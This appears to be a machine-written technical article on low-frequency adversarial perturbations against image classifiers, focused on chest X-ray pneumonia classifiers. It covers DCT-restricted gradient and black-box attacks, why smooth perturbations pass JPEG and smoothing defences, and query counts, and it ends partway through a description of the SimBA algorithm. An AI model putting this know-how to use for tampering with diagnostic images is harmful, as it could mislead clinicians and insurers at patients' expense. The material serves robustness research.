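# Low-frequency adversarial perturbations against medical image classifiers

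## Image frequencies and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these changes most closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. The familiar kind looks like faint static, with thousands of pixels each changed by a few grey levels. A low-frequency adversarial perturbation is smooth, such as a slight shadow over part of the picture or a gradual change in brightness from one side to the other. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) found in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that limiting an attack to smooth patterns made harmful changes easier to find. The patterns also got past defences such as JPEG compression, which work mainly by discarding fine detail.

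Adversarial perturbations are a natural concern in medical imaging. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that payments often depend on a diagnosis, which gives clinics and insurers a motive to tamper with images. Hospitals also take images in standard positions at standard exposures, so an attacker does not have to allow for changes in light or angle. Smooth shading also occurs in medical images that no one has tampered with.

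### What a diagnostic classifier takes in and puts out

Kabak, Baran and Çil (2026), in *Application of deep learning methods*, trained four neural networks to classify adult chest X-rays from one Turkish hospital as normal or pneumonia. They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and divided its grey values by 255, so that they ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The networks had been pretrained on colour photographs and expected red, green and blue channels, so the researchers converted each grey image to three channels. Each input therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

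The output is a single score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 is a prediction of pneumonia. Their best network classified 87.1% of the test images correctly. Classifiers with more categories usually produce one score per category and predict the category with the highest score.

The threshold of 0.5 is a choice that sets the operating point, the trade-off between sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tested a system that flags consolidation, the dense patches typical of pneumonia. Lowering its threshold from the developer's 0.185 to 0.044 raised sensitivity among outpatients from 53.2% to 97.9% and cut specificity from 86.9% to 29.4%. A perturbation that raised an X-ray's score from 0.15 to 0.20 would flip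 the diagnosis at a threshold of 0.185, but not at 0.044 or 0.5.

### Raising the loss within a budget

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For an X-ray that does show pneumonia, a common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the pneumonia score: 0.11 when the score is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down over many images. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes one image to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as

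$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the weights, δ the perturbation and *S* the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Guo and colleagues posed the problem the other way round and looked for the smallest change that alters the label. The two versions yield different statistics, a success rate at a fixed size in one case and an average size in the other, and a reader cannot compare them directly.

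The set *S* is the perturbation budget. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each value, so that |δ| ≤ ε. A typical ε is 8/255, which on an 8-bit image means that no pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 grey steps, about 3% of the range from black to white. An L2 budget limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. If every one of the 150,528 values changes by 8/255, the L2 size is 12.2. With an L2 budget of 12.2, an attacker could instead switch 148 values from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

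Both budgets are stand-ins for what a person would notice, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures of perceptual similarity to future work. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels or flipping their signs changes neither its L-infinity nor its L2 size. Brightening the whole X-ray by 8 grey levels therefore uses as much of either budget as adding random static of plus or minus 8, though the two look nothing alike and a classifier may respond to them very differently.

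### Two ways to compute the change

The standard methods use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 150,528 slopes that gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs the gradient only once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

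Every value moves by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. Their explanation of why this works starts from a weighted sum. If a score adds up *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, the sign pattern shifts it by ε*mn*, or about 4,700*m* for the pneumonia classifier's input and ε = 8/255. A pattern of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out. With equal-sized weights, it would typically shift the sum by about 12*m*, nearly 400 times less. Experimenters use such random patterns as controls, to separate the effect of the optimisation from that of merely disturbing the image.

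FGSM treats the network as if it were linear over the whole budget, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back into the budget after each step. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping every value that differs from the original by more than ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. They could not rule out rare, much worse perturbations, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a strong test but is not proven robust.

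Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02, about five grey levels, against a classifier for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) on chest X-rays. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%.

### What the attacker knows and wants

That result came from a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says they are studied to measure the worst case. The definition also includes adaptive attacks, whose designers know which defence they must defeat.

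In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's output. If the output is a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the score changes. If it is only a label, the attack is harder, because most small changes leave the label the same. Guo and colleagues put the number of queries needed for a black-box attack on a standard photograph classifier at 10,000 to 100,000, compared with as few as ten gradient computations for a white-box attack.

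In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids querying the target by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the target. When Finlayson and colleagues did this with a separately trained network, accuracy on the chest X-rays fell to 15.1%. They labelled the attack black-box, but the substitute had the same architecture as the target, and NIST would class an attack with that kind of knowledge as grey-box. Perturbations from a less similar substitute might well reduce accuracy less.

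Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted one has to produce a particular answer *t*. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form of FGSM, which steps downhill on the loss for *t*:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

With only two categories the distinction vanishes for a single image, since the only wrong answer for a normal X-ray is pneumonia.

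It comes back once the attacker wants one pattern for many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined a universal perturbation as a fixed pattern *v*, no larger than a set limit, that changes the predicted label of most images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

In this formula, $\hat{k}(x)$ is the predicted label, ξ is the budget and δ is the share of images whose predicted label the pattern may leave unchanged. (This δ is unrelated to the perturbation δ above.) With a limit of 10 grey levels, one such pattern changed the predicted label of 93.3% of the photographs in a validation set.

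That percentage counts changed labels, whether or not the original label was right. Other studies count differently, which can greatly change the reported result. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021) built universal patterns for a classifier of normal and pneumonia X-rays, using only the classifier's scores. Their untargeted patterns pushed most images into the pneumonia class. Half the test images were already in that class, so the share of changed labels could not rise much above 50%. For a targeted attack on the same class, they counted every image labeled pneumonia, which was about 50% before they added any pattern. A pattern that turned every label into pneumonia would therefore score about 50% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

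### Spatial frequency in medical images

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The haze of fluid in a lung and a gradual darkening towards one edge of a film are low frequency. The trabecular pattern, the network of thin struts inside spongy bone, is high frequency.

In *A new anisotropy index on trabecular bone radiographic images*, Brunet-Imbault, Lemineur and colleagues (2005) isolated the bone's struts on heel X-rays by removing slow changes in grey level caused by overlying fat and imaging artefacts. They replaced each pixel with the average of a 25 by 25 pixel box around it, about 2.6 mm on a side, and subtracted that blurred image from the original. A smaller box would have removed some of the bone pattern. The *YOLOv11-MFF* paper, which describes a network for finding abnormalities on chest X-rays, similarly assigns organ shapes and positions to low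 frequencies, tissue texture to middle frequencies, and edges and noise to high frequencies.

Whether a frequency counts as high depends on the pixel grid. A chest film about 35 cm wide, shrunk to 224 pixels, has pixels roughly 1.6 mm across, about fifteen times as wide as those in the heel study. Shrinking removes trabecular texture before the image reaches the classifier. It easily preserves lobar opacity, a whitening of a whole section of lung and one of the findings that Kabak and colleagues accepted as pneumonia.

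### The cosine transform and the frequency ratio

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) makes "low frequency" exact. It rewrites a *d* by *d* image *X* as a grid *V* of coefficients, each the strength of one cosine pattern. Its building block is a single cosine wave along one side of the image, where *i* is the pixel's position and *k* sets how fast the wave runs:

$$c_k(i) = N_k \cos\frac{\pi k\,(2i+1)}{2d}$$

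The constant $N_k$ is $\sqrt{1/d}$ for *k* = 0 and $\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other *k*. One such wave running down the image, multiplied by another running across it, makes a two-dimensional pattern. The coefficient measures how strongly the image overlaps with that pattern, which is the definition Guo and colleagues use in a more compact notation:

$$V_{k,l} = \sum_{i,j} c_k(i)\,c_l(j)\,X_{i,j}$$

The sum covers every pixel, with *i* and *j* running from 0 to *d* − 1. The inverse adds the patterns back together and recovers the image exactly:

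$$X_{i,j} = \sum_{k,l} c_k(i)\,c_l(j)\,V_{k,l}$$

The indices *k* and *l* are the numbers of half-waves down and across the image, so the low-frequency coefficients are in the top-left corner of *V*. The first coefficient, $V_{0,0}$, is *d* times the average brightness. Brightening every pixel of a 224 × 224 channel by 8/255 raises it by about 7 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The transform preserves the L2 norm, so an L2 budget is the same in pixels and in coefficients, but an L-infinity budget is not.

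To build a low-frequency perturbation, the attacker picks a frequency ratio *r* between 0 and 1, fills in the top-left *rd* by *rd* block of coefficients, sets the rest to zero and applies the inverse transform. For a 224 by 224 colour image and *r* = 1/8, the block is 28 by 28. It has 784 coefficients per channel, or 2,352 over three channels, which is 1/64 of the full 150,528.

| Ratio *r* | Block per channel | Coefficients, three channels | Shortest wave along a side (pixels) |
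|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 8.1 |
| 1/8 | 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 16.6 |
| 1/16 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 34.5 |
| 1/32 | 7 × 7 | 147 | 74.7 |

On the chest film above, the 16.6 pixels at *r* = 1/8 correspond to about 26 mm on the patient. Much of the brightness of a lobar opacity lies in the same low-frequency range. An attacker who alters the X-ray before it is copied into colour channels can change 784 of 50,176 coefficients. Both counts are a third of those for the three-channel image, so the proportion is still one in 64.

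Studies set different upper limits for low frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, divided the spectrum into 64 bands and counted roughly the lower half as low frequency, a much higher limit than *r* = 1/8. Koga and Takemoto set the limit at 9.4%, or 28/299 for images 299 pixels wide. This appears to be a share of each side, comparable to *r*, in which case they kept under 1% of the coefficients.

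Gradient attacks are easy to restrict to low frequencies. The attacker takes the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of the gradient, sets every coefficient outside the low-frequency block to zero and transforms back. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) uses the same method with masks that keep only low, only middle, only high or randomly chosen frequencies. The random mask is a useful control because any restriction shrinks the search space, and comparing the low-frequency mask with it shows whether low frequencies have an additional advantage.

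Under an L-infinity budget, FGSM and PGD take the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square wave with abrupt edges. Maiya and colleagues note that their L-infinity perturbations therefore contain high frequencies, while their L2 perturbations stay strictly inside the chosen band. A "low-frequency" attack made with a sign step can carry some fine detail that a low-pass filter would remove.

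### Added and multiplied changes

Everything so far adds a pattern to the image, *x* + δ. A smooth change can also multiply it, with each pixel scaled by a slowly varying factor *b*:

$$x'_{i,j} = b_{i,j}\,x_{i,j}$$

Medical scanners naturally produce this kind of shading, which is usually called a bias field. Where *b* is 1.05, a dark lung pixel at 0.2 rises by 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, and a bright spine pixel at 0.8 rises by 0.04, or 10.2 grey levels. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 would allow the lung change but not the spine change, though both come from the same 5% increase.

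Multiplying a fine wave by a slow one gives two fine waves at slightly shifted frequencies, so the difference between the shaded image and the original contains the edges of the ribs and every other detail, scaled by *b* − 1. That difference does not fit in the top-left block of the DCT even when *b* does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *b* + log *x*, so the smooth part can be separated again. Subtracting a local average, as Brunet-Imbault and colleagues did with the heel X-rays, removes almost all of an added drift. If the drift is multiplied, the subtraction evens out the brightness but leaves the contrast of the fine texture altered.

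## Analysis: why smooth changes pass filters and move a classifier's output

The heel X-ray method subtracts the local average and keeps the fine detail. A noise filter keeps the average and removes the detail, so it protects well against fine-grained noise but hardly at all against smooth changes in brightness.

### A filtering example

The simplest noise filter replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 square centred on it. Suppose a perturbation adds and subtracts 8 grey levels in a checkerboard pattern. Every square then holds five changes of one sign and four of the other. Four pairs cancel, so the filter reduces the change at each pixel from 8 grey levels to 8/9 of a grey level, a ninth of its original size.

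Now take a smooth perturbation with the same peak, half a cosine wave across 224 pixels. It brightens the left edge by 8 levels, fades through zero in the middle and darkens the right edge by 8. Neighbouring pixels never differ by more than about 0.11 of a grey level, so averaging them does next to nothing. If the filter mirrors the image at its borders, it multiplies each pattern in the DCT grid by

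$$h_{k,l} = \frac{1+2\cos(\pi k/d)}{3}\cdot\frac{1+2\cos(\pi l/d)}{3}$$

with *k*, *l* and *d* as in the DCT formulas. For the single half-wave this comes to 0.99993, a loss of less than one part in 10,000. Even the fastest pattern in the *r* = 1/8 block, with 27 half-waves each way, keeps 91% of its amplitude.

A larger box helps little. Averaging over 25 by 25 pixels would blur away most texture but reduce the half-wave by only 0.5%. The box would have to be 448 pixels wide, twice the width of the image, to cancel the half-wave completely. Any filter that removed shading on that scale would also remove much of a lobar opacity.

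### How far a smooth change can push the score

A perturbation that passes the filter helps an attacker only if it also changes the classifier's output. A small change δ to the image moves the classifier's score by roughly *w*·δ, where *w* is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. For a given L2 size, this shift is largest when δ points along *w*, so the smallest perturbation that shifts the score by Δ has an L2 size of about Δ/|*w*|.

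Write *P* for the operation that keeps the low-frequency block of coefficients and sets the rest to zero. A smooth δ has nothing outside that block, so *w*·δ equals *Pw*·δ, and the smallest smooth perturbation has size Δ/|*Pw*|. The smooth attacker therefore needs a change larger by the factor

$$\frac{|w|}{|Pw|}$$

which is never below 1. If the low-frequency block holds 10% of the squared gradient, the factor is √10, or about 3.2. An attacker who can compute gradients, faces no filter and wants the smallest possible change has no reason to be smooth.

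The same factor limits what a filter can do without altering the low frequencies. In the linear picture, an ideal low-pass filter in front of an unchanged classifier removes everything in *w* outside the block. The attacker then has to use *Pw*, which takes a perturbation 3.2 times the original size.

An attacker who cannot compute gradients is in a different position. Let *n* be the number of input values and *K* the number of coefficients in the block. A random direction of fixed L2 size has a mean squared effect proportional to |*w*|²/*n*, because the gradient is spread over all *n* dimensions. For a random smooth direction the figure is |*Pw*|²/*K*. The smooth direction's advantage is the ratio of the two:

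$$\frac{|Pw|^2}{|w|^2}\cdot\frac{n}{K}$$

If low frequencies make up 1/64 of the dimensions and hold 10% of the squared gradient, a random low-frequency perturbation produces, to first order, a mean squared output shift 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 times that of an equally large random perturbation across all dimensions. Taking the square root, the typical shift is about 2.5 times as large.

| Share of squared gradient in the *r* = 1/8 block | Extra size of the best smooth perturbation | Mean squared effect of a random smooth direction, relative to an unrestricted one |
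|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (evenly spread gradient) | 8.0 times | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 32 |
| 90% | 1.05 times | 58 |

Searching by trial turns this advantage into fewer queries. Suppose the attacker tries one random direction at a time, watches the score, and steps forwards or backwards depending on which way it moved. If the total L2 size of all the steps is *B*, the number of directions needed in the linear model is about

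$$Q \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\, n\left(\frac{\Delta}{B\,|w|}\right)^2$$

as long as *Q* stays well below *n*. For a smooth search, *K* replaces *n* and |*Pw*| replaces |*w*|, which divides the count by the same 6.4. Say the best unrestricted perturbation has size 0.5 and the attacker will accept 5, about 3 grey levels per value. Searching all frequencies of a 224-pixel colour image takes about 2,360 directions, and searching the smooth ones takes about 370.

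Searching only among smooth changes therefore takes fewer queries but requires a larger change to the image. An attacker with many queries and a tight limit on the size of the change should search all directions. An attacker with few queries and a loose limit should search the smooth block, and this is the kind of attacker Guo and colleagues had in mind. The 10% in these examples is invented. Any share above 1/64 gives the trial-and-error attacker some advantage, but the real share has to be measured.

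### Measured sensitivity and the dispute over high frequencies

The first Fourier analyses began with a question about universal perturbations. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) starts from the fact that a convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image. A wave that enters such a layer comes out as the same wave, made stronger or weaker. A stack of these layers with no non-linear steps can only rescale waves, so the direction that disturbs it most is a wave.

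They then tested this on real networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One fixed wave, limited to 10 of 255 grey levels, changed the predictions of four networks on 34.6% to 49.7% of images. Random noise under the same limit changed predictions on 8.2% to 11.5% of images. The most effective waves were in the middle of the spectrum.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped the error rate for each wave on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Ordinarily trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. PGD perturbations against the CIFAR-10 network contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Yin and colleagues rejected the common inference from such results that adversarial perturbations are a kind of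 high-frequency noise, which had led many people to propose JPEG compression as a cure, because a network that is fragile at nearly every frequency will also fail at low ones if somebody searches there.

Maiya and colleagues went further and argued that perturbations have no characteristic frequency and that their frequencies depend on the dataset. They found that the DCT components of a perturbation that moved the output were high-frequency for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of it, these components were in the low to middle range even before any special training. They also trained networks with 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum missing. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. If they are right, much of the belief that perturbations are high-frequency came from testing on CIFAR-10.

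The quantity in the linear argument can be measured, and Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) came closest to doing so in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They proved that the Fourier transform or DCT of the gradient is the gradient with respect to the frequency coefficients, which makes |*Pw*|²/|*w*|² a meaningful share. They computed this share for many circular frequency bands, averaging over 1,000 images. It peaked at middle frequencies for standard ImageNet networks, at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 networks, and at low frequencies for networks trained on photographs of house numbers. PGD perturbations had nearly the same spectrum as the gradient of the network they attacked, as expected, since PGD follows the gradient.

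This supports Maiya and colleagues against the high-frequency view, though saying that the spectrum follows the dataset is a little too simple. Among networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that InceptionV3 leaned towards low frequencies and a vision transformer towards middle and high ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the spectrum to both the dataset and the model's own bias. Some of the remaining disagreement is about terminology, since Maiya and colleagues use a wide low band that can include sensitivities others call middle-frequency.

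The dispute also conflates where an unrestricted attack puts its energy with whether an attack confined to smooth patterns can succeed. An unrestricted attack puts its energy wherever the gradient is large, while the success of a smooth attack depends on |*Pw*| and the budget. Finding many high frequencies in an unrestricted perturbation therefore doesn't establish whether a smooth attack can succeed.

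Tests that remove frequencies from an image measure which ones a network relies on to classify it. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that most ImageNet models classify best from low frequencies and gain little after the first high-frequency detail is restored. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a standard network on 25 ImageNet categories and then removed every wave with more than 37 cycles across the image. Accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 77.2%. These results are compatible with a gradient that peaks at middle frequencies, because a network can find most of its evidence in coarse structure and still react strongly to changes in finer detail.

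### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with correct labels, shifts the network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues suggested that this makes it much easier for a network to learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all the datasets and architectures they examined.

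The later studies measured accuracy as a low-pass filter let through more of the spectrum. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, did this with attacks of strength 0, 4, 8 and 12. With normal training, accuracy on clean images kept rising as more frequencies were restored, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then collapsed. With adversarial training, accuracy levelled off early, and restoring the high frequencies made little difference because the network was barely using them.

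Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch draw on all the others. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at ε = 8/255 and filtered the results. For ordinary convolutional networks, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% as the filter widened, then fell to 0%. At the lowest frequencies, it was almost the same as accuracy on clean images. For the transformers, attacked and clean accuracy already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low and middle frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed an early gap, but their accuracy did not collapse later.

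The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a poor guide to how filtering would fare against an attacker who knows about the filter. Their attacks faced no filter and could use every frequency, so the experiment shows which frequencies happen to do the damage in such an attack. Their conclusion that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks therefore goes too far.

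Chen and colleagues' transformer result is harder to reconcile with that of Krishnamachari and colleagues, whose transformers were sensitive to middle and high frequencies, though the two studies used different datasets and measures. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites work that treats attention as a low-pass operation that damps high frequencies layer by layer, which would fit Chen and colleagues' result. It seems too early to state a rule for transformers.

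A shift towards low frequencies need not make a network weaker against smooth attacks, because the measurements above are mostly shares, while robustness depends on absolute size. If adversarial training cuts |*w*| to a third and raises the low-frequency share from 10% to 90%, |*Pw*| stays the same, since √0.9/3 = √0.1. The network becomes three times as robust to an unrestricted attack but no more robust to a smooth one.

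The evidence on absolute size is mixed. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. They also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Their own averages over five severities are less one-sided. Fog lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 6 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by 15. Contrast changes lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 14 points and the adversarially trained network's by 10, and brightness changes hardly affected either. Maiya and colleagues used optimised perturbations instead of random ones and found that adversarial training helped across the whole spectrum on ImageNet.

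Lower-frequency perturbations are also not necessarily smooth. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measured the frequency below which half of a minimal perturbation's power lies. It was 0.442 cycles per pixel for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 0.316 for one trained to resemble the visual cortex of mice, which needed perturbations more than twice as large. All of the robust CIFAR-10 networks they compared, including seven adversarially trained ones, had lower values than the standard networks. But a wave at 0.316 cycles per pixel is only about three pixels long, too short to look like smooth shading. On ImageNet, they found the simple contrast between low and high frequencies less accurate.

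### Frequencies that medical classifiers use

There is less medical evidence, and most of it comes from studies of something other than attacks. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring *w* in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*. They pretrained one network on ImageNet and another on RadImageNet, a collection of about a million radiology images, then fine-tuned both on small sets of lung CT and knee MRI scans, with 375 training images per task. The ImageNet network had larger gradients at middle to high frequencies, while the RadImageNet network had larger ones at low frequencies. Fine-tuning pushed the peaks somewhat higher but left the overall shapes largely unchanged.

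Lu and colleagues wanted to find out which network would rely on scanner noise, and the RadImageNet version relied on it less. In the linear model, the same preference raises the share of the gradient that smooth perturbations can exploit. Whether it also raises |*Pw*| is unknown, because they compared normalised curves and attacked neither network. Pneumonia classifiers pretrained on colour photographs, like those of Kabak and colleagues, would probably start closer to the ImageNet pattern.

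Mammography results were similar for networks that started from random weights. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred 720 breast-screening exams at several strengths. Blurring made their networks worse at separating cancers from other findings, both for microcalcifications (tiny specks) and for soft tissue lesions, which radiologists read about as well when blurred. After the networks were trained on blurred images, blurring no longer reduced their performance on soft tissue lesions. So the coarse structure of these lesions held enough information, and ordinary training had led the networks to rely on fine detail as well.

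In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained classifiers to detect three findings, using chest X-rays from one hospital, and tested them on four public datasets. They grouped the test images by the shape of their frequency spectrum. Performance varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups of the same size and mix of labels. Grouping by the amount of energy alone explained much less. The balance between low and high frequencies therefore seems to matter for the classifiers' performance. However, this is a correlation found in ordinary images, so it cannot show that changing the balance would change a diagnosis.

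### Where the linear argument stops

The gradient approximates the score well only close to the original image. A smooth perturbation has to be several times larger than an unrestricted one, so the gradient predicts its effect less accurately. Tsuzuku and Sato warned that their analysis might not hold in deep networks, partly because max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so mixes waves. They thought max-pooling might explain why two of their architectures were harder to fool than the rest. The factors 3.2 and 6.4 are best taken as a guide to direction and rough scale.

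The argument also fails where pixel values reach their limits. The air around a patient is often pure black on an X-ray and cannot get darker, so a smooth darkening stops abruptly at the outline of the body. The change that reaches the classifier therefore contains an edge.

A perturbation's spectrum alone does not determine its effect. In the survey *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) recommend training on images with a diverse range of frequencies, to prevent a bias towards any one of them. Yin and colleagues tried something similar for fog, training a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The positions of the light and dark patches, and how they relate to the underlying image, evidently matter too.

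Multiplied shading escapes the derivation altogether. If a slowly varying factor *b* scales the image *x*, the score moves by about

$$w\cdot\big((b-1)\odot x\big) = (w\odot x)\cdot(b-1)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since *b* − 1 is smooth, the relevant quantity is the low-frequency part of *w*⊙*x*, and *w* alone may mislead. Imagine a classifier that responds only to a fine checkerboard texture. Its gradient has no low-frequency part, so *Pw* is zero and no added drift can move it, at least in the linear model. Multiply the image by 1.05, however, and the texture gets 5% stronger, along with the score. A classifier can look safe from smooth changes on a plot of its gradient's spectrum and still be open to the shading that scanners produce.

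## Experiments on photographs

The linear argument leaves one quantity to be measured: the share of the squared gradient that lies in the low-frequency block. The first indirect estimates came from experiments on photographs. Nearly all of these experiments used ImageNet, and many attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

### Random noise and a white-box test

Guo and colleagues began with random noise, which needs no optimisation. They drew random coefficients inside the top-left block of the DCT, scaled the resulting pattern to a fixed L2 size and added it to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Larger noise fooled ResNet-50 more often at every frequency ratio *r*. At equal size, noise with *r* near 1/8 fooled it most often, and noise spread over all frequencies fooled it least often.

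That shows how often a blind guess succeeds. To find how small a smooth perturbation can be and still fool the network, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that uses gradients to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the margin by which the network scores the correct label above the others. For the smooth version, they restricted each gradient to the low-frequency block.

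| Ratio *r* | Coefficients | Success rate | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 |

When restricted to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error grew 2.5 times. In the linear model this ratio equals |*w*|²/|*Pw*|², so the low-frequency block would hold 1/2.5, or 40%, of the squared gradient. If the gradient were spread evenly across the coefficients, the block would hold under 2%.

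The 40% is a rough estimate because it comes from the ratio of two averages, which a few hard-to-fool images can dominate. The nearest wrong label may also differ between the two attacks, so that they follow different gradients, and the gradient changes as the image changes. For the *r* = 1/16 row of the table, the same calculation gives a share of 17% in 1/256 of the dimensions. That would make random noise more effective at 1/16 than at 1/8, but the noise experiment found the optimum near 1/8. Some of the hardest images probably dropped out of the average at 1/16, which would make its share look too large.

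### Searching without gradients

Guo and colleagues first tried smooth searching in the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels. The attack starts from an image the classifier gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves towards the original photograph in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The smooth version draws its steps from the low-frequency block. It also chooses *r* separately for each image by running several searches in parallel and repeatedly abandoning the worse half.

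An attack counted as successful if the mean squared error was below 0.001, equivalent to a change of about 8 grey levels at every pixel. The median successful run took 1,128 queries with smooth steps and 4,020 without. Smoothness may not explain the whole difference, because the original attack uses two queries per iteration, while the smooth version keeps the size of its random step fixed and uses only one. The original attack still needed about 1.8 times as many iterations.

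They also modified an attack called NES (natural evolution strategies), which estimates the gradient by adding many small random patterns and measuring how the score changes. With *r* = 1/2 and a particular wrong label as the target, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444. A block with *r* = 1/2 contains a quarter of all coefficients, so under the linear model the number of queries can fall by at most a factor of four.

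The ordinary and smooth boundary attacks differed most clearly when the classifier was defended. Guo and colleagues transformed each image before classification, using either JPEG compression at quality 75 or rounding each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels. They used only photographs that the network still classified correctly after the transformation. The ordinary attack made no progress against either defence. The smooth attack reduced the average error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without any information about which transformation was in use.

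The filtering argument predicts the JPEG result. The result for rounding to 3 bits is harder to explain because rounding is not a low-pass filter. The levels are 36 grey steps apart, so most small changes disappear and a few move a pixel to the next level. A smooth change may do better because it pushes whole patches of similar pixels over a rounding threshold together, but the experiment did not test this.

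### SimBA and its cosine waves

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the search to a few lines of code. Their method, SimBA, needs the classifier's score for the correct label and a list of directions at right angles to one another. It works as follows:

1. Pick a direction at random from those not yet used.
2. Add a step of size 0.2 in that direction. If the score for the correct label falls, keep the step.
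3. Otherwise subtract the step instead, and keep that if the score falls.
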